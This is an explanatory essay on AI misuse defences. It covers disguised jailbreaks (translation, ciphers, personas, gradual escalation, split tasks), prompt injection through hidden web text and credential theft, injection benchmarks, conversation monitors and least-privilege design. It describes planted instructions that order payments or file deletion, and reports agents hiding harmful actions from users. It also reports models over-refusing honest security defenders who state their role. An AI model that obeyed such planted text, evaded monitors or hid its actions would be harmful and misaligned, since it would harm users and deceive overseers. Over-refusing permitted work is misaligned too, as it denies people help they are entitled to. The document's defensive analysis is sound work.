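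To test whether a model's judgement of harm is separate from its tendency to refuse, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. When they shifted the model's hidden states towards those typical of harmful requests, the models tended to answer yes. When they shifted the hidden states towards refusal instead, the models still tended to answer no, so pushing a model to refuse had not changed its judgement of the request.

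Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact. So even when the safeguard responds to the form of a request, the assistant may recognise that the Portuguese question asks for an ending and still answer it, because recognition did not lead to refusal. More Portuguese examples might help, but a stronger link between recognition and refusal could cover many languages at once. *HARC* (2026) proposes such a repair and reports the same separation between the two signals in five model families.

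I would treat this as the most useful refinement of the 2023 account, but not as a replacement for it.

The evidence covers only some jailbreaks and mostly small open models, and *HARC* hypothesises that the separation between recognition and refusal is linked to successful attacks. Mismatched generalisation may also explain why recognition doesn't lead to refusal, if safety training taught the model to connect the two only for familiar kinds of text.

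### A filter may understand less than the model

The library's classifier is a separate safeguard, kept small so that it can check every message with little computation. If it works only in English, it can't interpret a question in Portuguese, even though the assistant can. Wei and colleagues therefore argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

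In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no filter significantly faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which hide a message cryptographically until someone has done a set amount of computation. If a harmful request is hidden in such a puzzle, a model that runs for long enough can open it and read the request, but a much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

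The theorem shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary filters usually fail. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, though they point out that attackers have exploited other weaknesses that once looked artificial. The library has a more ordinary problem, which it could reduce by buying a classifier that reads Portuguese.

Even a classifier that can read a text may classify it by the wrong features. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested seven guard models, which are classifiers that label content as harmful or harmless. Adding a standard refusal phrase to the start of harmful answers caused all seven to relabel some of those answers as harmless. The training data may explain this. One dataset had no examples of harmful answers that contained a refusal, and in another they made up only 0.26% of the relevant part. The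 classifiers had apparently learned to treat apologetic answers as safe, which is another case of mismatched generalisation, this time in the filter.

Adding the missing examples should help. Another repair is to base the filter on the main model's own hidden states. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that reads the harmfulness signal in those states. It performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated guard model, across the types of jailbreak they tried. This reduces the gap between filter and model because the detector uses the model's own representation of the request. It fits Ball and colleagues' conclusion that filters without access to a model's internals cannot guarantee safety, although their proof doesn't show that filters with such access can.

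### Matching the repair to the rewording

The table pairs each of the reader's options with the cause it would mainly exploit. The pairings are inferred from the mechanisms, not measured, and one rewording will often exploit several causes.

| Rewording | Main cause in the library | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Portuguese | Nearly all the refusal examples are in English, and so is the classifier's training | Refusal examples in more languages; a classifier that reads every language the assistant reads |
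| Encoding in symbols | The assistant can decode the question but the classifier can't | Decoding before the check; a detector that reads the assistant's hidden states |
| Euphemism about luck running out | The safeguards react to telltale words such as "ending" | Training on paraphrases; a stronger link between recognition and refusal |
| Ballad of the whole plot | Finishing the poem competes with refusing | Training that rewards a refusal over a finished poem; an explicit decision before the answer |
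| Table with a row per chapter | The answer is under way before the ending comes up | Training on answers that stop partway; a fresh check during the answer |

The library can narrow down the cause by asking the assistant separately whether a reworded question seeks an ending. If the assistant says yes even though it answered the question, it probably recognises such requests but fails to refuse them. If it says no, it may need to learn that questions of this kind count as requests for endings. A model's account of its own judgement isn't fully reliable, so this test can suggest where to start repairs but can't confirm the cause.

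### Are more capable models safer or more exposed?

A model that understands intent better should be better at recognising a disguised request, so these problems might shrink as models improve. Some of the evidence supports this. In the 2023 tests, role-play attacks worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on the more capable GPT-4. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analysed a large public red-teaming competition, found some tendency for more capable models to be less vulnerable.

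But the tendency was unreliable. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness, and the study concluded that capability and robustness had little or no consistent relationship. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the technology company Cisco, also warns against reading too much into good scores on single-prompt tests. It cites meta-analyses that link such scores to growing capability rather than to real progress in safety. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its warning is consistent with the competition results.

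More capable models may be more exposed to reworded requests because they understand more disguises. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to understand requests in a common text encoding, which protected it by accident. GPT-4 could read them and sometimes complied. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found a related pattern in newer models. They put science questions through 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, and measured how much worse the models answered. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest thinking effort. The gap arose partly because stronger models could decode ciphers that weaker ones could not.

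This comparison shows how accurate the answers are once an attacker's disguise has worked. It scored answers to science questions rather than refusals of harmful ones, so it doesn't show that disguises work more often on stronger models. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed more reasoning, so an attacker who uses a disguise still gets less accurate answers on harder tasks.

Two studies compare capability with the success of attacks. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that models which produced better plans, articles and code were also more likely to carry out harmful actions under attack. Some of this may reflect competence, since a weak agent can fail at a harmful task for the same reasons it fails at a useful one. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that larger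 models were more vulnerable to certain automated attacks, but that the effect was weaker in GPT models. The paper attributes this to stronger safety training and argues that such training has to scale with model size.

Neither claim holds as a general rule. Greater capability gives a model more ways to interpret a disguised request, but safety training largely determines whether it then refuses. That would help explain why FAR.AI found large differences between leading models. The claim about exposure is stronger in one respect, because a successful bypass of a capable model is more useful to the attacker.

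If the library replaces its assistant with one that reads twenty more languages, the new assistant may recognise a question about the ending in all of them. The library still has to test whether the assistant refuses to answer in each language, and upgrade the classifier, which still handles only the languages it did before.

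## How false context misleads a model about who is asking and why

The reader in the library could ask in plain English who the thief is, instead of rewording her question, and falsely claim that she is the novel's editor and needs to check a new edition. The assistant and the classifier both understand the question. If they let the answer through, it is because of that false claim.

Contextual misdirection is giving a model false information about who is asking, why, or what the request is part of. A classifier that reads Portuguese and decodes symbols would stop many semantic tricks, which disguise the wording of a request, but it wouldn't help against contextual misdirection, which doesn't depend on disguised wording. An attacker can also combine the two methods by giving the false context in Portuguese.

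Contextual misdirection also differs from prompt injection because the deception comes from the user rather than an outsider. It most closely resembles social engineering, the security term for tricking people into giving away access or information. A caller who falsely tells a receptionist that he works in the IT department is telling the same kind of lie as the editor, but to a person. The receptionist can call the IT department, ask for a badge, or remember that someone tried the same story earlier that week. A model often has only the conversation to go on, and a user it refuses can usually start a new one and try a different story.

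### Five families of false context

The editor falsely claims authorisation by asserting a role or permission that would make the request acceptable. In cybersecurity, a user might claim to be a penetration tester or to own the system in question.

An invented harmless project hides the real purpose of a request. The reader might say she is writing a quiz for a book club whose members have all finished the novel. An attacker might describe his target as a practice machine in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking competition.

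A user can use fiction or a persona to move a request into an imaginary setting. The reader could ask the assistant to play a librarian in a town where everyone discusses endings freely. This family is close to semantic tricks, since a story also changes the request's form. It becomes misdirection when the stated purpose is false, as when someone asks for a story only to get the instructions inside it. A novelist who wants a convincing burglar may send the same request honestly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says the model should weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone is using it as a shield.

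Gradual escalation begins with questions that nobody would refuse to answer, then moves step by step towards a harmful request. Each question looks like a natural follow-up, so the conversation seems more innocent than it is. Kumari gives the example of Crescendo, a technique that Microsoft described in 2024. Microsoft said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

The last family splits a task into innocent-looking parts. The reader asks who was in the greenhouse in chapter three, whose gloves the detective found, and who left the village at the end. No single answer names the thief, but together they identify him. Unlike gradual escalation, splitting can work without a final request that reveals the aim. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that the attacker doesn't have to trick the model into answering, because each part is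 harmless by itself. He may not even have to lie if he leaves out what the parts are for.

Attackers can mix these families. Cisco's researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, say that real attackers split tasks, adopt personas, escalate gradually and reframe a request after a refusal.

### How models respond to stated context

Context affects what models do. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, present two requests for identical actions on a company's cloud storage. Three leading models refused one because its preamble declared a malicious purpose, and complied with the other. An attacker can avoid that refusal by leaving out that statement.

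The effect of a reassuring context is harder to predict. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave models security tasks that ranged from explaining a flaw to building a working exploit. For 50 of the tasks, it added a short introduction in which the user claimed to be doing a lab assignment, working on a security team, testing a client's system or running a benchmark. Three of the five models hardly changed their behaviour. With the lab assignment claim, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused 20.8% of the risky requests, down from 54.5%. With the same claim, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but its compliance with safe ones fell from 53.4% to 37.0%.

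These changes may reflect the companies' filters more than the models themselves. Across the full benchmark, filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of refusals by the closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. Someone who lies to get help from one of these models has to get the false story past the filter first.

Honest users can also be refused more often when they explain themselves. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the user's authorisation or defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rewrote those prompts without the statements, the refusal rate for the same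 tasks fell to 13.7%. The models all dated from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but the newer result for Opus 5.5 points in the same direction.

False context can also misrepresent what the assistant has already agreed to or refused. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, put 50 ambiguous security questions to eight models, sometimes after a forged history in which the assistant had twice accepted or twice refused the same question. The models complied 75.3% of the time with no history, 81.0% after forged acceptances and 57.8% after forged refusals. The refusals had the larger effect, but an attacker would have no reason to forge them. In a smaller test, the models also complied more often after forged acceptances of an unrelated request than after forged refusals of one.

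### The argument from unverifiable context

These results might suggest that developers only need to train models to judge context better. There is an argument that such training can never be enough:

1. For dual-use work, whether a request is acceptable depends on who is asking and under what authority.
2. The text of a conversation does not verify either.
3. A liar can write whatever an honest user would write.
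4. Text alone therefore cannot separate the liar from the honest user.

Suppose a warehouse owner hires a tester to find out whether anyone could break in, while a burglar is planning to rob the same warehouse. Each man sends an AI assistant the same message, which says that the owner has hired him to test the building and asks how to open the loading-bay lock without a key. If the assistant receives nothing else, it performs the same calculation for both and is equally likely to refuse either man.

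Bayes' rule shows how much the assistant could learn from the message. Let B mean that the sender is a burglar, T that he is a tester, and M that he sends this exact message. The probability that the sender of the message is a burglar is

P(B | M) = P(M | B) × P(B) / [P(M | B) × P(B) + P(M | T) × P(T)]

Here P(B) is the prior probability, the share of burglars among everyone who asks how to open this lock. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask, of whom 200 are burglars and 9,800 are testers, so the prior is 2%. If 30% of each group would use this wording, the probability after reading the message is 0.3 × 0.02 / (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98), which is still 2%. The 30% cancels out, as would any other figure shared by both groups. The subject of the question is also evidence, but the prior already accounts for it because it covers only people who ask how to open this lock.

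A verified account is a signal from outside the text. Suppose the developer offers these accounts to security firms, and 60% of the testers have one, as do 3% of the burglars, through theft or fraud. That makes 5,880 testers and 6 burglars with verified accounts. If the message comes from a verified account, the probability that the sender is a burglar falls from 2% to 6/5,886, or about 0.1%. If it comes from an unverified account, the probability rises to 194/4,114, or about 4.7%. Verification is informative because it is 20 times as common among testers as among burglars, and a burglar can't get it just by writing a claim in the message.

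Whether the assistant should answer also depends on the stakes. Suppose an answer is worth b to each tester and lets each burglar do extra harm h. Answering everybody does more good than harm if 9,800b > 200h, or h < 49b. The limit on h is 980b for verified accounts and about 20b for unverified ones. Verification therefore lets the developer give testers some answers that would be too dangerous to give to everyone.

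Anthropic recommends similar reasoning without the algebra. In its constitution, it asks the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. The model should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. It can help with other tasks even if most of the people asking mean harm, because they could do little damage or the remaining users benefit greatly.

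### Testing the premises

The requester's identity matters less for some requests than for others. Anthropic intends the classifiers on Fable 5 to block requests for ransomware, malware development or the sabotage of power and water systems, whoever makes them, because attackers would gain far more than defenders. It intends to allow debugging and log analysis for everyone. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, so even the prohibited list has exceptions in principle. The requester's identity matters most for work between these extremes, such as penetration testing.

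Linder and colleagues would shrink that middle ground by ignoring what users say about their purpose. They assess how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise it requires. They weigh these against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such help. Under this policy, attackers gain nothing by lying about their purpose, but honest testers can't get more help by explaining theirs. Content is also hard to grade. Three security experts used a four-point scale devised by Saebo and colleagues to rate how far various demonstrations of a software flaw would take an attacker towards a working attack. Pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, although they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a demonstration was in the safer or riskier half.

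The second premise is true of text, but a developer can use evidence from outside the conversation. Linder and colleagues suggest basing access tiers on how thoroughly the developer has checked a user's identity, and verified-access programmes apply this idea. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block high-risk dual-use work until the company has better ways to limit access to known good actors. In effect, Anthropic accepts the argument for these tasks and concludes that it needs outside evidence.

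Verifying a tester's identity, however, does not establish that he has permission for a particular job. A genuine tester with a verified account might ask about a warehouse whose owner never hired him. To rule that out, the developer would need evidence about each job, such as a signed contract or proof that the client controls the building. Providing it would be slow for a tester who takes on a new client every week, and it would give the developer confidential information about the clients' weaknesses.

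The third premise is most convincing for a single message. Over several weeks, a tester might ask what to put in a contract, how to avoid damaging the lock and how to write up his findings. A burglar has no use for this advice, and to pass as a tester he would have to keep asking such questions without contradicting himself. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, similarly argues that a user's claim to be a nurse deserves some trust when a long history fits it, but not when it appears in a first message. The essay adds that this rule has to work even if users largely know it.

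That requirement is hard to meet. A burglar who knows that questions about contracts earn trust can ask them too, or have another AI model write them. A consistent history is useful evidence only while it is much more common among testers than among burglars, and that difference shrinks as histories become easier to fake.

Suspicion of users who claim authorisation has the same weakness. Suppose 10% of testers mention their authorisation and 40% of burglars do. A mention then raises the probability that a user is a burglar from 2% to about 7.5%, so it would be correct to treat it as a warning sign. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned such a pattern from attackers' false claims, which would help explain why honest students fared worse when they mentioned their role. But once burglars notice the pattern and stop mentioning authorisation, the safeguard will mainly penalise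 honest testers who explain themselves.

The conclusion follows for identical messages, but a safeguard can be useful without separating users perfectly. If the burglar has to spend weeks building a false history or pay for a stolen account, he may give up or choose another target. The safeguard achieves little, though, if he can quickly find a video on how to open the lock. The assistant can also give both men a limited answer, for example that this type of lock is weak and a stronger one would be better. That gives the tester a finding to report to his client without teaching the burglar how to open the door.

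The argument therefore rules out safeguards that rely on judging a user's honesty from one message, but not those that use outside evidence, limit what everyone can get or deter lying. Anthropic adds that a user who gives false context takes on at least part of the responsibility for the resulting harm, which may be fair to the model but doesn't help the warehouse owner.

### Why split tasks defeat checks on single messages

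*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines this kind of attack formally. The attacker divides a harmful goal h into requests q1 to qk. Together the requests are enough to achieve h, but no single one is.

A safeguard that checks each request separately can miss a harmful task that an attacker has split across several requests. If the task is divided well, no single request is harmful, so making the check more accurate won't help. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses this property to build a test from 253 harmful tasks. It splits each task into about six parts so that no part contains both a capability and the specific details that make it harmful. The researchers checked that the parts looked benign by showing them to three guard models without the rest of the task.

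A monitor that reads the whole conversation can connect the parts of a split task. Pramod and colleagues compared monitors on simulated conversations with AI agents, limiting false alarms to at most 10% of harmless conversations for each monitor. Monitors given only the agent's latest message caught 78.4% of the split tasks, compared with 94.3% when they were also given everything before it. The first figure is probably that high because the agent often did something openly harmful, such as emailing stolen passwords to an outsider. An attacker who asked only for information and put the pieces together without the agent would leave less for a monitor to detect if it read only the latest message.

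Detecting a split task is easier than detecting it at the right time. Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the first alarm came after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it had achieved the attacker's goal. Even at its best setting, the monitor that saw the whole conversation raised its first alarm within that window in only 43.3% of cases. Most mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

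False alarms would also be a serious problem in a real service, where attacks are rare. If 1,000 of a million conversations were attacks, a monitor with these rates would catch about 943 of them and also flag up to 99,900 harmless conversations. More than 99 in 100 alarms could be false, so the developer could not reasonably ban users based on an alarm alone. The catch rate might also be lower in practice. One AI model wrote all the agents' messages in the test, and Pramod and colleagues caution that the results do not show how well the monitor would detect attackers who deliberately try to evade it.

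The history of a conversation can also make a model more cautious. Yang and colleagues led eight models through a security task in stages, from an explanation to a limited demonstration, before asking for another version. Compliance fell to 57.2%, compared with 74.2% when they made the same requests directly. It fell in six models and rose in two. Of 105 responses that changed from compliance to refusal, 57 referred to earlier parts of the dialogue, compared with only 14 of 298 that remained compliant.

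This means that an attacker who spreads a task over a long conversation risks giving the model more evidence against him. It doesn't show that gradual escalation fails in general, because the dialogues followed a fixed script and kept the original request in view, whereas a real attacker would hide his aim and adapt after each refusal.

An attacker can split a task into parts and open a new conversation for each, so that the model doesn't see them together. The developer can still connect the parts by checking the whole account. If the attacker asks about a warehouse lock in one conversation and when the night guard takes his break in another, the two questions together are more worrying than either alone. An attacker who uses several accounts forces the developer to link them through something outside the text, such as shared payment details. If he also uses several companies' models, there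 may be no single developer with enough of the parts to recognise the task.

A monitor benefits from seeing more history only if it keeps track of what matters. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that merely saw more history missed it, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious developments caught it. Linder and colleagues expect that judging sequences of requests would catch more split attacks, though not all. Their real-world example of such an attack is GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

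The library's software could keep quite a simple running record of which clues about a novel each account has received, across all its conversations, and stop giving clues before they identify the thief. It would also sometimes refuse clues to a student who had finished the book and was writing an essay about them.

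## Hidden instructions that turn an AI system against its owner

The library's record of clues is useful because the reader is the one trying to mislead the assistant. In prompt injection, the user is innocent, and an outsider has left the misleading text in a web page, an email or a file. NIST also calls this "agent hijacking" when the target is an AI agent.

### Why a model can mistake content for a command

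A spreadsheet can display the words "delete this file" in a cell without deleting anything, because the program treats those words as data. A language model doesn't separate data from instructions, as David C pointed out, so it has to infer which parts of a single stream of text to follow.

Developers put markers between the parts of a prompt, which an attacker can imitate. Software can remove exact copies of a marker from a web page before the model reads it, but nccdavid warns that the model may still accept a rough imitation, because it interprets text instead of applying fixed rules of syntax.

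Training the model to ignore every command in outside content would make it much less useful. For example, a user who asks it to install a program by following the setup guide wants it to act on instructions that someone else wrote. The model therefore has to judge whether each instruction serves the user's request, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

### A web page with an order in it

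Suppose a gardener asks an assistant to summarise a web page about building a pond. The page's author has added an instruction in transparent text for any AI system to write like a bird. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google's researchers found a real instruction of this kind, "Tweet like a bird".

1. The assistant's software downloads the page and extracts the text. The gardener can't see the transparent line in her browser, but the extracted text includes it.
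2. The software joins the system prompt, the gardener's request and the text of the page into one prompt.
3. The model calculates a reply. Its training to follow instructions makes a birdlike reply more likely, while its training to favour the user's request makes an ordinary summary more likely.
4. If the planted line prevails, the gardener gets a summary full of chirping. Otherwise she gets an ordinary summary, perhaps with a warning that the page contains a hidden instruction.

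The gardener would probably blame a glitch, since she never saw the line. Other planted instructions are malicious. Google searched an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint, in a separate search, found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites. These searches count planted instructions, so they don't show how many assistants obeyed one.

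### How tools and credentials determine the damage

If the gardener's assistant can only write summaries, the worst outcome is a bad summary. Mayur Sewani of Forcepoint, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, considers such a tool low-risk, but an agent that can send email, run commands or make payments a high-impact target. The table compares assistants with different powers reading the same page.

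| What the assistant can do | What a planted order could cause | A limit on the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Write a summary | False or promotional claims in the summary | Links to the source, so that the user can check |
| Read private files and contact websites | Private data sent to the attacker | No contact with new sites once a private file is open |
| Send email | Fraudulent messages in the owner's name | A person approves new recipients |
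| Run commands on a computer | Deleted files or stolen passwords | A sealed-off environment with copies of the files |
| Make payments | Money sent to the attacker | A spending cap and a list of approved payees |

Forcepoint found pages with planted text meant to exploit several of these powers. One page contained instructions for AI systems to credit a particular consultant and recommend his services. Another contained instructions for a $5,000 payment, and a third contained instructions for coding assistants to delete files. Such text is harmless if the assistant lacks the tool needed to carry it out.

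To steal data through an AI assistant, an attacker usually needs one that can both read private files and send information out. Many office assistants can do both. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an attacker could extract data without the user clicking on anything.

The damage can last longer if an assistant reveals credentials. The harm from one fraudulent email may end with that email, but an attacker who obtains a password can use it from another computer until someone cancels it.

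### GTG-50020 and the keys in the sandbox

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attack whose main loss was credentials. Anthropic calls the attacker GTG-50020, a Russian speaker with financial motives who had previously targeted hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one earlier intrusion, the attacker took about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

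The attacker then moved on to the AI industry, targeting a vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running tests. By injecting malicious instructions, the attacker obtained the credentials held in the sandbox, including the vendor's production API keys for several AI providers. An API key is a kind of password that lets software use a service at the key owner's expense, and production keys are the ones the vendor's live products rely on.

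With these keys, the attacker could run further attacks at the vendor's expense and under its name. Some were against the vendor and others against unrelated targets. The case involves both senses of "weaponised", since the attacker turned the vendor's system against it and also used AI models as tools.

A follow-on campaign targeted roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The attacker repeated a method that had already worked, with small changes for each company. The stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model, and the attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed. Anthropic says the attacker never compromised Anthropic's systems and that the stolen keys came from its customers' environments. It doesn't say how many of the targeted companies lost anything.

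A sandbox restricts what a program inside it can reach, but it doesn't protect a key that the program can read and that also works elsewhere. The vendor could have limited the loss by giving the sandbox test keys that had a low spending cap and expired quickly. It could also have kept the keys outside the sandbox, in a service that added them to approved requests. An attacker who controlled the sandbox might still have misused the service for a while, but couldn't have stolen the keys.

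Anthropic saw GTG-50020 and several other attackers use prompt injection to take production keys from services that connect customers to AI models, and stolen keys are easy to sell. Anthropic advises companies to protect AI keys and agent integrations as seriously as other production credentials.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

A company choosing a model for an agent needs to know how often planted instructions succeed against it, but developers' figures are hard to compare. In 2026, VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents. Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of use, OpenAI and Meta for one each, and Google for none.

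Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives different developers' models the same tests, and has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, and it draws attacks from public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models. New attacks matter because defences that stop old ones may fail against them. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou argues that fixed tests create a false sense of security, and reports that 15% to 50% of attacks developed against one model also work on others.

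*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user. Every model failed at least once, so a user can't rely on the agent's own account of what it has done.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best in the tracker's prompt injection benchmark. Attackers compromised them within 15 attacks in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases, respectively, according to iAfrica, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. Anthropic's models were close behind. NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. All three figures come from press coverage because the tracker's main page highlights other benchmarks.

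UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies that the 15 attacks are all different. If each succeeded independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attacks would succeed is

1 − (1 − p)^k

On that assumption, 2.3% within 15 attacks corresponds to about 0.16% per attack, and 94.3% to about 17%. But the assumption fits poorly with results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. A single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, from which the formula predicts 38% within ten attacks and 99% within a hundred. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. Attacks probably succeed easily on some test cases and almost never on others. The single-attempt rate is therefore a poor basis for predicting how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

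Comparing results over time is also risky. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% within 15 attacks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 20.0%, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Opus 5's score would have beaten both of December's leaders. The tracker now refers to version 2.0 of the benchmark, and newer attacks may be harder to resist, so these results don't mean that the best models got worse.

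Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also runs private evaluations for AI developers, so it has commercial ties to some of the companies it ranks. NVIDIA helped develop 12 of the other benchmarks, yet its model came last in this one.

A low score also doesn't mean that a model is immune. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a competing benchmark built around long office tasks, reports successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, says its benchmark is the only one known to have successfully attacked the model. That is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5%, though the two companies agree that attackers can compromise the model.

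### Training models to rank their sources

Developers can reduce these rates by training models to follow the instruction hierarchy, which ranks content from a tool below the user's request. The training examples contain conflicts between sources, and the model earns a reward for following the higher-ranked one. In the pond example, it would learn to treat the line about birds as part of the page it is summarising.

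This training appears to work better when the conflict between instructions is obvious. Cross reports that in OpenAI's own tests, published in October 2026, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on its instruction hierarchy but 97.13% of indirect ones, or about one failure in 10,000 compared with one in 35. The two sets of attacks may differ in difficulty, but another plausible reason for the gap is that a model reading planted text has to recognise that an outsider wrote the instruction before it can rank it correctly. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

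Developers can also add checks around the model. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 in a web browser, where 3.70% of attacks succeeded against the model alone. With two safeguards added, none succeeded across 129 scenarios. One safeguard checked what the model read for planted instructions, and the other reviewed risky actions before the model carried them out.

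Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but it doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were independent and typical, a system that failed in 2.3% of them would have about a 5% chance of passing all 129. Real attackers also look for unusual cases and adapt once they know the defence.

### Designing for a model that has been deceived

A company can also assume that an attack will eventually succeed and design the system so that a deceived model can do little. The main principle is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs for its current task. For an AI agent, this involves several decisions:

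- Which data can it read? An assistant answering one customer's question needs that customer's records, not the whole database.
- What can it change? An agent that checks stock levels doesn't need permission to alter them.
- Whom can it contact? A list of approved addresses makes it harder to send stolen data out.
- How long does its access last? A key that expires after an hour is worth less to a thief.
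- Which actions need a person's approval? Large payments and permanent deletions are obvious candidates.

Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because a planted instruction may override any that exist only in the system prompt. It should also fill in the approval screen, taking the recipient and amount directly from the payment system, because a compromised agent could describe a fraudulent transfer as a routine one.

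A company can go further by using one model to read outside content and another to use the tools. The first model has no tools and returns only a restricted answer, such as a date or a yes or no. The second never sees the original text. If the content contains a hidden order to send an email, the first model cannot send the email or pass the order directly to the second. The attacker might still get a false date into the calendar, so the system also needs to check the answer.

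A model that reads outside content can reveal a secret in its prompt even if it only answers yes or no. nccdavid describes attacks that recover hidden information through many such answers. Each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so five are enough to identify one letter of the alphabet. The reliable fix is to keep secrets out of that model's prompt.

### The case for distrust, and its cost

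In 2024, nccdavid advised treating the model itself as a potential attacker, which implies least privilege: giving the model only the access it needs. On this view, watchdog models and similar checks can add protection but should not be the main defence, because they too can fail unpredictably.

Models have become much harder to deceive since then, but even a low failure rate justifies distrust. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 planted instructions in a year, each with a 0.2% chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 86%. Clustering of the kind seen with Opus 4.5 would lower that figure, but the risk would still be too high for an agent that could empty the company's bank account. Better training makes attacks less likely to succeed, and least privilege limits the loss when one does, even if the company switches to a weaker model.

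Cisco's researchers similarly conclude that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. They tested models with hostile conversations rather than planted content, so their results support outside controls in general more than any particular defence against prompt injection.

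Restricting an agent's permissions can rule out useful tasks, because many of them require the same permissions that make it dangerous. If a company asks an agent to pay the invoices that arrive by email, the agent has to read text from outsiders and spend money based on it. The rule against trusting the model, taken literally, would forbid this. Splitting the work between two models helps with standard invoices, but an unusual one may contain a discount or a query that doesn't fit the restricted answer format.

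Requiring approval for every payment would make the agent safer, but the company would save less time. If the agent asked for approval 60 times a day, the accountant might also stop reading the requests. The company could instead let the agent pay known suppliers up to a fixed amount and ask for approval only when the supplier is new, the amount is unusual or the bank details have changed. The accountant might then have three requests a day and enough time to check them. An attacker could still get a small false invoice paid in a known supplier's name, but the money would go to the supplier.

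An agent's freedom should depend mainly on the worst thing it could do with its permissions. A company can reasonably let a robust model draft replies or sort files unsupervised if its mistakes are easy to undo. A score of 2.3% is a good reason to choose one model over another, but not to let the agent change a supplier's bank details by itself.

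## How safeguards catch disguised requests and what they cost

Limits on an agent's permissions protect its owner but do little when the attacker is the user and only wants an answer. The developer then has to recognise harmful requests despite their disguise, without blocking too many honest ones. Classifiers do most of this screening, and the developer has to decide what they should block.

### Four categories of cyber request

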